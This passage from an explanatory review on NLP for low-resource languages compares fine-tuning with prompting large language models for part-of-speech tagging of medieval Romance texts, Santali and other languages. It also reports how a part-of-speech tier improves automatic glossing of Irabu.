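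The gain from fine-tuning depended on the amount of labelled text. Training on about 47,000 Catalan words raised the score by 20 points over the prompt with no examples. Training on about 2,000 French words raised it by one point, and the result was slightly worse than prompting with the nine words. The French test has only about 500 words, so one point is about five words.

Schöffel, Garces Arias and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Factors for Enhanced POS Tagging*, found the same pattern with Gemma 2. On the short French treatise, Gemma 2 scored 88.2% with examples in the prompt and 84.1% with fine-tuning. On the Occitan saint's life and a longer Spanish text, it scored nine to ten points higher with fine-tuning.

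Adding Catalan to the training data raised scores on Occitan by nine points and on French by almost ten. Gemma was already proficient in French, so the Catalan probably helped there by giving it practice with the labels. Yet adding 36,000 words of Occitan raised French scores by only two points. Schöffel and Garces Arias caution that they cannot separate the effects of corpus size, genre and language relatedness. Labelling differences are another possible factor. Annotators of the Occitan text corrected the output of a tagger for modern Occitan, and converting different annotation schemes to Universal Dependencies may have left some inconsistencies.

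The results by label also suggest that labelling decisions matter. Training Gemma on all three languages raised its F1 on Occitan subordinating conjunctions from 58.0% to 94.6%, but its F1 on adjectives rose by only two points. The conjunctions had by far the largest gain in Schöffel and Garces Arias's table, although the paper concludes that content words tend to benefit more. Occitan *que* can be a coordinating conjunction, a subordinating conjunction or a pronoun, so consistent examples of how to label it could affect many words.

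The 2025 comparison of seven models gives clearer evidence that language knowledge also matters. Pooling seven medieval texts raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points, but it helped most when the model had been pretrained on little Romance text. Most of the gain came from Mistral 7B, which was pretrained mainly on English. Mistral gained 14.3 points on the Occitan saint's life, while Aya, an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on several Romance languages, lost 1.5. Aya also outperformed two models with 14 billion parameters.

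### How many labelled sentences are enough

No study here compares a zero-shot prompt with taggers trained on increasing numbers of labelled sentences, so the point at which a trained tagger beats the prompt has to be estimated from scattered results. In isiXhosa, a pretrained encoder trained on roughly 5,500 labelled words beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero-shot score by 22 points. With 5,000 labelled words, a small tagger without pretraining beat GPT-4o by 12 points in Syriac but lost to it by 33 in Ancient Greek. The number of labelled sentences needed depends on how well the prompted model already does and whether the trained tagger starts from a pretrained encoder. A few hundred sentences is a reasonable first target for a language that large models tag badly.

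Far fewer labelled examples can help when a model has only a narrow set of patterns to learn. Fisch, Guo and Barzilay (2019), in *Working Hard or Hardly Working*, gave a parser only part-of-speech tags and tested it on 15 languages outside its training data. Describing each language's typical word order to the parser raised its average score by at most 2.0 points. Fine-tuning on ten sentences of the language raised the average by 4.8 points, and the Japanese score by 15.4. Because the parser never saw a word, this gain must come from word order and the annotators' rules for linking words, not from vocabulary.

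In *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, Kamath and Vajjala (2025) trained name taggers on human-labelled sentences and on labelled sentences written by a language model. In 11 languages, including Tamil, Igbo and Slovak, 100 human-labelled examples could train a better tagger than much larger synthetic sets of up to 5,000. Producing the synthetic data also took many human labels, because each of 500 requests to the model included ten real examples. A tagger already trained on a related language often did better without further training than after training on synthetic text.

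*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* reports learning curves for classifying whole texts. For news topics in African languages, 100 labels produced on average 72% of the full-data score, and 400 produced 90%. For the sentiment of tweets, the figures were 63% and 78%. Taggers should need fewer examples, because a labelled sentence of 20 words gives a tagger 20 labels, while a labelled text gives a classifier one.

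Labelled examples do little good if the model cannot process the language's text. In *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) tested three small models on topic classification in 20 languages. After fine-tuning on labelled Santali, an Indian language with its own script, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 25% it would have scored by always choosing the most common topic. Its tokeniser splits almost all Santali text into single bytes.

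Li and colleagues then put one unlabelled sentence and its English translation into the prompt. Accuracy rose by more than 22 points on average where it had been below 30%, and by less than seven elsewhere. The example contained no label, so the gain seems to come from knowledge of the language. But it depended on choosing a sentence similar to the test sentence, and random sentences often lowered accuracy. The English translation may have helped only by revealing the topic.

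### A part-of-speech line for Irabu

Irabu is an endangered Ryukyuan language of southern Japan. Linguists who document such languages usually write a line of glosses under the text but seldom add a line of parts of speech. In *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation*, Shimoji (2026) measured how much that extra line helps, using 47 minutes of recorded speech to train a small network that predicts grammatical glosses.

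The morpheme *ga* has six possible glosses. Between two nouns it usually means "of", as in *otoo=ga fini*, "father's boat". Before a verb it marks the subject, as in *taa=ga tur-tar*, "who took". It can also mark emphasis, and Shimoji's 32 tags give it a different part of speech in that use, so the tag determines the gloss.

The table shows the share of grammatical glosses that the network got right, with and without parts of speech supplied by the linguist.

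| Training speech | Without parts of speech | With parts of speech | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67.1% | 76.5% | 9.5 |
| 12 minutes | 72.3% | 83.9% | 11.6 |
| 23 minutes | 82.2% | 89.0% | 6.8 |
| 47 minutes | 88.8% | 93.3% | 4.5 |

With part-of-speech tags, 23 minutes of speech gave results as good as 47 minutes without them. Glossing takes about an hour of expert work per minute of recording, so the tags could save around 24 hours, less the time spent on tagging. The tags add knowledge of Irabu, but it comes from the linguist, who has already done part of the analysis in choosing each tag. Shimoji also devised the tags and labelled both the training and the test data, so another linguist's tags might help less.

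Automatic tags removed almost all of the benefit. With tags from Shimoji's own tagger, which was 88.1% accurate, the gain fell from 4.4 points to 0.4. Where the tagger was wrong, glossing accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 49.4% when the network had no tag. Simulated errors suggest that a tagger needs to be 92 to 96% accurate to produce a gain of 1.6 to 3.2 points.

Accuracy on whole words and 17 labels is a different measure, but most zero-shot scores on African and Indigenous Brazilian languages are far below that level. Shimoji's annotation tool avoids the problem by predicting glosses only after the linguist has corrected the parts of speech.
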